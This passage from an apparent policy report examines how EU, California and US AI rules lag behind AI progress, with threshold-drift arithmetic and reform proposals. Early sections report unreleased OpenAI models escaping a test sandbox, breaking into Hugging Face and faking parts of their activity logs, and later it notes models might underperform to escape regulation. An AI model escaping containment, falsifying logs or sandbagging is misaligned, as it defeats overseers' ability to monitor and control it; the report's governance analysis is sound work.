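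California's law applies whether or not a model is on the market, and large developers' regular reports to the state cover internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. But those reports deal only with catastrophic risks. The EU Act covers smaller harms, though it may not apply to unreleased models.

### What companies had to report in California

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because the break-in caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Senator Scott Wiener's press release for the bill had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have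 to report.

The second reason is less certain than the first. The statute's exception for evaluations applies to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if the test was designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking. In late August, after Snow's testimony, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the deception if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

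The public cannot check what companies have reported. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The state's yearly summaries, which have not yet begun, will contain only anonymised figures, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

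Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in. Mission Local does not report the investigation's legal basis. One possible basis is SB 53, under which a large developer can face penalties for failing to follow its own published safety framework, regardless of the harm done.

### What companies did voluntarily

Neither law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, because both let companies set their own limits on risk. The public learned of the break-ins in July because the companies chose to disclose them. Again without an order from any authority, OpenAI stopped the tests involved and redesigned its testing environment, and Anthropic limited itself to evaluations without open internet access.

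These decisions came faster than any official response. Anthropic searched its logs because of what OpenAI had published, and reported its own cases nine days later, before the EU's powers took effect.

OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could investigate. METR and Redwood Research examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem. The AI Office's questions cover more than this investigation did, and the companies are not free to refuse them.

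Reporting is voluntary, and KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. KQED also cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

### New thresholds or existing powers

A different compute threshold would have changed little, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had duties under both laws. Guru noted one exception, a model in Anthropic's incidents that was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lowered now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. This is a fair criticism of SB 53, which requires reports only about frontier models. But Anthropic's models gained access with very basic techniques, so a threshold low enough to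 cover every model that could do the same would cover far more companies than either authority could supervise. Rules on how companies test agents that can reach the internet would address the problem more directly.

Changing what counts as an incident would have made more difference. On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI company to seek changes to SB 53, asking California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would have included the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not an incident disclosed the day before the request, in which another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A harmless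 escape is worth reporting because it gives the authorities a warning before anyone is hurt. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right. The bill's final text required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in increased that risk, but it could not have relied on the absence of deaths or injuries.

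The EU did not need to amend the Act to start questioning the companies, because legislators had decided in 2024 when its powers would begin. It didn't need special rules for agents either. The European Commission still describes its regulatory thinking about them as "only preliminary at this stage" in its published guidance. If those powers had begun in August 2025, when the companies' duties did, the Commission could have demanded information about Mythos in April. Having the powers earlier would probably not have prevented the July break-in, since the Commission would first have had to know that something was wrong inside OpenAI. Even with the powers in place, its first requests took 22 days.

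California had an office ready to receive a report of the break-in, but its law, SB 53, did not require one. Newsom's spokesperson told critics that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and that definition kept the break-in from being reported.

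## How long each route takes, and how far AI moves meanwhile

The revision lags in the European and American cases range from about three months to nearly four years. The length of the formal procedure explains only part of the difference, as some rules stayed the same because the people with the power to change them did not use it.

### The routes compared

"Computed" marks a lag that follows from the procedure but that nobody has yet tested in practice.

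| Route | Who decides | Revision lag | Used so far | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EU law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | AI Act: 45 months from proposal to first duties. Its general-purpose chapter: 32 months from ChatGPT's release | Yes | Only by another statute |
| EU amendment | The same | 15 months for the high-risk delay, 11 for the ban on sexual images | Yes, once | Only by another statute |
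| Delegated act on the compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | About 6 months (computed) | No, in 28 months | By another delegated act |
| Yearly EU review | The Commission reports, and a delegated act or statute must follow | 12 months to the report, at least 15 to a new high-risk list (computed) | Once, with no change to the rules | Nothing to reverse until someone acts on it |
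| EU code of practice | Independent experts write it and the Commission assesses it | 12 months for the first version | Written once, never revised | Fairly easily, and signatories can withdraw |
| California's recommendation | The Legislature and governor, on a department's advice | 10 months by urgency statute, 19 by ordinary statute (computed) | Not yet | Only by another statute |
| US agency rule | The agency, within its statutory powers | About 4 years on average with comments first. An interim final rule can bind on publication | Yes | In a day if the agency stops enforcing it, though one formal repeal took 18 months |
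| US executive order | The president | 3 months from signature to first duty | Yes | In a day, by the next president |

The lags are measured from somewhat different starting points. The lag for the executive order starts at its signature, and the lag for the AI Act as a whole starts at its proposal. The evidence behind both was older, so these figures are minimums. The lag for the code starts at the first invitation to take part. The six-month figure for a delegated act assumes three months of consultation and drafting, roughly what the Commission needed for its 2025 guidelines, and three months for objections.

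In the United States, the quickest routes are also the easiest to undo, but an EU delegated act is harder to undo than its speed suggests. Under Article 97, as amended, acts already in force remain valid even if the European Parliament or the Council revokes the Commission's power to adopt them. If Parliament came to regret a new threshold after the objection period, changing it would require the Commission to act or a new statute to be passed.

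### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose the computation behind the largest training run grows by a factor g each year. Over a revision that takes L years, it grows by g^L. If legislators set a threshold M times as high as today's largest run, the frontier reaches it after t years, where g^t = M, so

t = ln M / ln g

Epoch AI estimates that g is 5, with a range from 4 to 6. The table also includes a slower case, in which training runs grow only as fast as the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has increased 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

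| Revision lag | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 18 months | 4 times | 8 times | 11 times | 15 times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 64 times | 125 times | 216 times |

The same figures give M. At the current rate, a threshold must start at 2.2 times today's largest run to stay above the largest runs for six months, 11 times for eighteen months and 125 times for three years.

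The slower case could become realistic, because training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely and developers may soon reach the longest run that makes economic sense. But spending showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Since a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, this suggests their computing power is growing about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year. Both figures include the computing that serves customers, so they are only a rough check on g.

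Biden's executive order offers a test of the formula. If we work back from Grok 4 and assume fivefold growth a year, the largest training run in October 2023 used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The order's threshold of 10^26 was 3.3 times as high, so the frontier should have reached it after nine months, in July 2024. But in September 2024 the Commerce Department thought that virtually no model in use exceeded it. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the formula gives minus ten months, because the largest runs had already passed that level when legislators agreed on it in December 2023. The formula is accurate enough for choosing a review date, but a few large training runs can move the real date by months. The size of today's largest runs is also extrapolated, since Grok 4's is still the largest known to Epoch AI.

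Legislators can at least see changes in compute coming. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers are already building much of the capacity that a slow legislature needs to plan for.

### What the growth figures leave out

A threshold covers nobody until the frontier passes it, so if M is greater than 1, the formula gives the time before the rule has any effect. After that, the threshold covers the leaders and a growing number of weaker models. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about two days. The threshold therefore still applies to the leading developers but no longer distinguishes them from the companies behind them.

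Growth in training compute also doesn't measure growth in capability, since developers can improve a model by refining it or by using more computation when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate the computation used in answering, cites reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model as two other ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. If more progress comes from such methods, g could fall while capabilities rise faster, and the table would make the rules look more current than they are.

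Revising a compute threshold more often leaves its other weaknesses in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the EU's threshold: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will remain useful as AI advances. Frequent revision mainly helps with the third, and regulators would still depend on the companies' own figures.

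### When seven months of progress arrive at once

Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. A jump like that gives lawmakers two deadlines: the arrival of the next model, which in this case came about two months later, and the date when the old trend would have reached the same ability, about seven months after the jump.

| When the response could take effect | Routes |
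|---|---|
| Before the next model (2 months) | A US control on a named model, an interim final rule, requests and restrictions under the EU's enforcement powers |
| Before the old trend catches up (7 months) | An executive order at the 2023 pace, a California urgency statute, a delegated act if work starts at once |
| Afterwards | An EU amendment or new law, a revised code of practice, changes after a yearly review, an ordinary California statute, a US rule with comments first |

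These are the best cases. An interim final rule takes effect quickly only if officials agree on a text, and the EU's enforcement powers began only after Mythos appeared.

Some borderline cases could be faster. A delegated act could take effect within weeks if Parliament and the Council both said early that they would not object. The emergency updates that the leading drafters of the EU's code wanted would have moved the code into the first row.

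Most of the routes in the first row apply existing powers to a particular company or model. They are quick because the general rule already exists.

Halving the revision lag is a good remedy for drift. Suppose a rule is up to date when officials begin a revision that takes L months. If AI progresses steadily, the rule falls another month behind every month, so it ends up L months behind, and the shortfall summed over the revision is L²/2. Cutting the lag from 18 months to nine therefore halves the largest shortfall, from 18 months of progress to nine, and reduces the total from 162 to about 40.

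After a jump of J months, the rule is J months behind from the first day. Leaving ordinary drift aside, the total shortfall over a lag of L months is J × L. For a seven-month jump, cutting the lag from 18 months to nine halves the total, from 126 to 63, but the largest shortfall is still seven months. With either lag, the new rule also comes too late to prevent harm in the first weeks. Attackers with access to Mythos, for example, might have found many of the flaws that Anthropic's partners found in the first month.

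The calculation treats every month of shortfall as equally harmful. If harm builds up evenly while a capability stays unregulated, halving the lag after a jump helps nearly as much as calculated. It helps much less when attackers can act at once and defenders eventually catch up, as with software flaws.

### Unused powers and slow procedures

The EU's power to revise its compute threshold is the clearest case of an unused power. The Commission's outside experts finished their work in June 2025. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold in early December 2026, it would normally have taken effect in March 2027, 21 months after the experts finished. Only three of those months would have been the objection period. Frontier training compute grows about 17-fold in 21 months, compared with 2.2-fold in the six months that a prompt revision would need.

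Cutting the objection period from three months to one would therefore have shortened the lag only from 21 months to 19, because most of the delay came before the formal procedure began. Leaving the power unused can be reasonable, since companies benefit from a stable threshold. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as a test of how adaptable rules fit with legal predictability. But an outsider can't tell whether the Commission decided to keep the old number or made no decision. The Commission does not have to report on how it has used its delegated powers until about the start of November 2028, more than four years after it received them.

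The 18-month wait for the US repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule also came from indecision rather than procedure. The EU's yearly review is a milder case because the European Commission did carry it out, though late.

In California, by contrast, the procedure takes most of the time. Twelve of the 19 months on the ordinary route come after the department's deadline, and only an urgency statute could shorten them. Notice-and-comment rulemaking by US agencies is slow for a similar reason.

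Two full statutes are exceptions to the expectation that lighter procedures are faster. The EU's Omnibus passed within eight months of its proposal, while the Commission left its power over the threshold unused. California's SB 53 took 265 days from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, less time than the Commission took to publish its review after the consultation. Legislators in both places faced a deadline, which was the start of the high-risk duties in the EU and the end of the year's session in California. Broad agreement on the delay also helped the Omnibus, and California's earlier debate over SB 1047 helped SB 53.

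### Numbers, general duties and the direction of change

In these laws, the numbers that measure what goes into an AI model have become outdated fastest. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) declares a "need for legislation to track the frontier" but defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of compute. Other numbers in the statute hold up better. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths for a catastrophe doesn't need to change as AI advances, because that many deaths remain just as serious.

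General duties, such as the EU's duty to assess systemic risks, last longer. But a rule may not last even if it leaves out a compute figure. California's definition of a critical safety incident has no such figure, yet in its first year state officials concluded that it did not cover the OpenAI break-in.

Governments also put changes that loosen the rules into effect faster than changes that tighten them. The Omnibus's delay to the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, while companies had until 2 December, another 128 days, to comply with its ban on sexual images. The difference is reasonable, because a company needs time to build safeguards but no time to stop preparing for a duty. The politics also favoured loosening. Raposo notes that the language around the Omnibus was about "simplification" and "burden reduction". Loosening was quick in the United States too, where the Commerce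 Department lifted the AI Diffusion Rule's duties in practice with a press release.

The EU's compute threshold is again an exception. Raising it would loosen the rules, as France and Germany wanted in 2025, but it has not changed. Tightening can also be quick when it applies to a single company, as when the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Among the EU's general rules, the fastest tightening is the ban on sexual images, which legislators added to the Omnibus.

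## Proposals for rules that adjust faster

A fixed rule changes only after someone notices that it is out of date and gets others to agree on a new one. In several of the European and American cases, those two steps took longer than the formal procedure. Reformers have proposed ways to shorten or skip them, such as definitions that update automatically, deadlines for officials, and emergency powers that a government can use immediately.

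### Thresholds relative to the frontier

A relative threshold compares a model with the best ones instead of with a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses one to define which systems independent auditors should examine. The definition covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best.

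The threshold is therefore the best score from a year ago. Suppose the best model today scores 160 on an index like Epoch AI's and the best model a year ago scored 146, in line with the recent trend of 14 points a year. The threshold would then be 146.

| | Best score | Threshold | Models the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 160 | 146 | All that score at least 146 |
| A year later, after steady progress | 174 | 160 | The leaders, while older models drop out |
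| A year later, after no progress | 160 | 160 | Only those that match the best |
| The day after a 14-point jump | 174 | 146 | The new model, and all the earlier ones |
| A year after the jump, with no further progress | 174 | 174 | Only those that match the new model |

A threshold that rises with the frontier removes most of the drift, because nobody has to revise it. It also applies from the first day to a model that jumps ahead. But the duties stay the same, so a company might have to run only the tests that suited last year's models.

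Brundage and colleagues note that very few systems would be covered if progress slowed. In the example, a stall means that a model that scores 150 is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. If the stall continues, weaker developers' models eventually reach 160, and the number of covered models grows again.

The threshold can be based on training compute instead of test scores. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that linking thresholds to the largest training runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest known run, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would put it at 5 × 10^25. Grok 4 would stay above the threshold for about 17 months at the current growth rate, or 30 months if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth therefore keeps models under this version of the rule for longer. But if one company trained a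 model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and competitors with models below that would immediately lose their duties. Basing the threshold on the largest run of a year earlier would at least give everyone notice.

Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about but harder to measure, and a company can't be sure before training how its model will score. Leicht objects that developers could train a model to do well on a particular test, or make it underperform to escape regulation, and that leaving the decision to an expert panel would create too much uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues accept that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable. General tests can also miss a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, that is dangerous in only one field, so they suggest that thresholds for particular risks could be added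 to the general one.

An agency could keep such a definition current. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a similar arrangement, in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency issues and updates a more technical one. The agency could replace a test once every leading model passes it. But updates would again depend on somebody acting, and the European Commission has left a comparable power unused.

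### Rules triggered by the company

Compute thresholds may also measure the wrong thing, which updating them would not fix. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. The paper proposes regulating the large companies at the frontier instead of particular models. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

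California's SB 53 would impose no duties on a company that spends $3 billion a year and builds a system from hundreds of small models working together, none of them trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The sample clause would cover that company and could apply to everything it does with those models. A law of this kind can also deal with risks outside any one model, such as careless protection of a secret training method. It can require regular reports, so regulators don't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

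Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates because leading companies change more slowly than leading models. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows tenfold in about 25 months and Anthropic's in about 20, not much slower than the 17 months for frontier training compute. The better argument for a spending threshold is that a small developer won't cross it just because chips get cheaper, as could happen with a compute threshold.

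A company could split its research among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. They acknowledge that they have no such answer for dangerous models from companies far behind the frontier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to expect this problem. In its model of AI progress, extra computation brings diminishing returns, so the advantage of very large models shrinks and developers with little capital may eventually get close to frontier capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think special rules for the leading companies would still be necessary in that case, but not sufficient.

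Others disagree about which measure best spares small companies. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that cost and compute tests fail to separate large firms from small ones, since both are trying to build successful models. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in which measure is chosen. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds in 2024 as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation.

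The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, combines all three measures. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, over the previous 36 months, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with such a model, $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would owe the heavier duties under the bill but not under SB 53, which requires revenue above $500 million. The bill would still not cover the company in the earlier example, which has hundreds of small models.

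### Requirements that tighten as progress speeds up

Under Basel III, the international standards agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy, and lift the requirement later. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar arrangement for the models that AI companies use or test internally, with safety requirements that tighten during a surge in capabilities and relax when progress slows.

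The trigger is a Capability Surge Index. It starts with a figure for each model, called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far. The index tracks how fast the total has recently grown across the most important AI companies. Two faster signals supplement it: results on tests of dangerous capabilities that cross a level declared in advance, and the rate of improvement on standard tests for AI agents.

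Suppose an industry has two companies. The first has a model with C = 4 × 10^26, A = 1 and R = 0.5, so its ECAR is 2 × 10^26. The second has a model with C = 2 × 10^26, A = 0.5 and R = 1, so its ECAR is 1 × 10^26. Three months later, the first company has doubled its training compute and the second has made its model as autonomous as the first company's. The industry total has doubled from 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, whereas growth in training compute alone would have raised it by about 50% at the current trend. A government coordinator would then have to explain publicly whether it was tightening the requirements, for instance by demanding more independent testing or slowing deployment. The coordinator would still make that decision itself, as bank regulators do.

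Companies would report their own figures. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Commerce Department's BIS receive them and CAISI handle the technical evaluation, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to demand such reports. The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute could do the same work.

The formula can miss a surge in autonomy because A is relative to the most autonomous system so far, so it stays the same if every company's models become more autonomous at the same rate. The total would then reflect only the growth in compute. The additional tests would have to detect the increase in autonomy, and they would also be the best chance of detecting a jump like Claude Mythos Preview's. Under Mehta's proposal, a test result can trigger tighter controls without waiting for the index.

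Companies could also manipulate their figures, as banks have done with their own risk estimates. Mehta's remedies include standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, outside audits and penalties for misreporting. Mehta also raises the harder objection that the index bases estimates on other estimates and may give false assurance. AI regulators lack the decades of reporting that bank supervisors had to build on. Bank supervisors also normally give up to 12 months' notice before raising the capital requirement, whereas Mehta wants the index to cover periods of weeks to a few quarters. For now, the index would be more useful as a reason to collect comparable data than as an automatic control.

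### Deadlines and expiry dates

A simpler remedy is to make officials decide by a set date whether to change a rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the decision with reasons, even if nothing changed. Outsiders would then know whether the government had chosen to keep a threshold, which they cannot tell with the EU's.

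The duty is still slow. If the bill became law in January 2027, the first review could come as late as January 2029. Raising the thresholds would then require notice-and-comment rulemaking, which takes about a year at best, and the increase could not apply until 180 days after publication. On that schedule, it would take effect in mid-2030 at the earliest, when frontier training compute would have grown about 280-fold on the current trend. The under secretary could also only raise the thresholds, so the review could adjust for growth in compute but could never extend the rules to a smaller model that had become dangerous.

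The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. A law could provide that a compute threshold moves to a tenth of the largest known training run unless officials choose another figure in time. The rule would then update even if officials did nothing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill with the opposite default. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

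Schrepel, writing in The Regulatory Review, would tie revision to events instead of the calendar. For example, the law would require a revision once the number of reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs passed a set level. This could respond sooner to a jump, if companies report incidents. California would not have counted the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not have to report it. Leicht adds that lawmakers get little political credit for a rule that does nothing until some condition is met.

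A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The expiry date gives Congress a reason to revisit the policy and limits the damage if it is a mistake. A sunset clause in a safety law would be riskier, because a deadlocked Congress would leave no rule at all. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Renewal also doesn't guarantee that Congress will reconsider a law. The draft act, for example, would extend a 2015 cybersecurity law from 2025 to 2035.

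### Emergency powers set up in advance

Even a prompt revision takes months, so the government needs to have the power to respond to a jump in AI capabilities before it happens. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act contains a detailed version of this power.

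If an auditor finds, for example, that a model can shut down power grids without human help, and concludes that catastrophe is imminent, the bill requires the auditor to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use through an order that binds the company on receipt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

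American drug law has had a comparable power since 1984. The government can quickly place a new substance under the strictest controls on a temporary basis, now for two years with a possible third, while it gathers evidence for a permanent decision. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power on a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, because makers kept altering the molecule to escape the existing list. Congress extended the order several times and did not make the controls permanent until July 2025, more than seven years later.

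An emergency order on AI would rest much more on judgement than the fentanyl order does, because a laboratory can check whether a sample has the chemical structure that order describes, but no test shows as clearly whether an AI model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. AI also changes faster, so the FRONTIER Act's shorter limits suit it better than a two-year order, which could outlast several generations of models. Like the fentanyl order, the bill accounts for small alterations, by normally extending an emergency order to models made by modifying the original's weights.

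Mehta warns that a regulator with strong powers over AI companies could use them to retaliate against those out of political favour. But officials may restrict models even without a formal power to do so. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". The bill would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so it could limit the executive as well as strengthen it.

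However, the criterion is narrow. It uses the same levels of death, injury and damage as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified. The bill's reporting rules would have been more useful in that case, since they count any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add requirements on containing models and was pushing for a committee vote in September.

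### The case against frequent revision

A threshold that changes during a training run disrupts a company's plans. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay would prevent this for most runs but would lengthen the revision lag. A formula also helps if companies can calculate its result in advance. The one-year-lag threshold changes constantly, but anyone can work out next year's value from today's scores, so it is easier to plan around than a fixed number that officials might change at any time.

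Frequent changes also favour large firms. If each revision takes 1,000 hours of legal and engineering work, a company with thousands of employees can easily absorb it, but a start-up with 20 loses one person's work for about half a year. Mehta accepts that heavy compliance costs can entrench the biggest companies, and would scale requirements to a company's capabilities and footprint. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products. High thresholds reduce this harm because companies below them can ignore most revisions.

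Lobbying is harder to prevent, because every revision gives companies another chance to weaken the rule, as they weakened SB 53 before it passed. New York's law initially covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado. The same risk exists in banking, where Mehta reports that US regulators tightened their framework for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of it in 2026. An automatic formula leaves less to bargain over later, though companies will fight harder over the formula itself.

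These objections are strong against rewriting companies' duties every year but much weaker against raising an outdated threshold on a known schedule. Raising the threshold relieves some companies of duties and requires little new work from those still covered.

### Staff, access and testing

Another view is that a law's wording matters less than whether anyone can apply it. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in independent safety evaluation of frontier AI together had only a few hundred full-time staff. METR had roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI had far less.

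Staff with access to a company's models and records can keep an assessment current without any change in the law. Brundage and colleagues point out that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to specify the conditions under which each finding holds, findings to lapse when those conditions change, and automated monitoring between full audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, which takes a similar approach, auditors of the largest developers would have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer held, and would lose their licences if technology made their methods obsolete.

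Expanding regulators' capacity would probably strengthen the EU's general duties more than redrafting them, because the duties already cover new dangers but depend on a small evaluation unit. More capacity would not have closed the gap in California's reporting rules. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect expertise to remain scarce even with unlimited money, and would therefore have regulators focus on a few companies.
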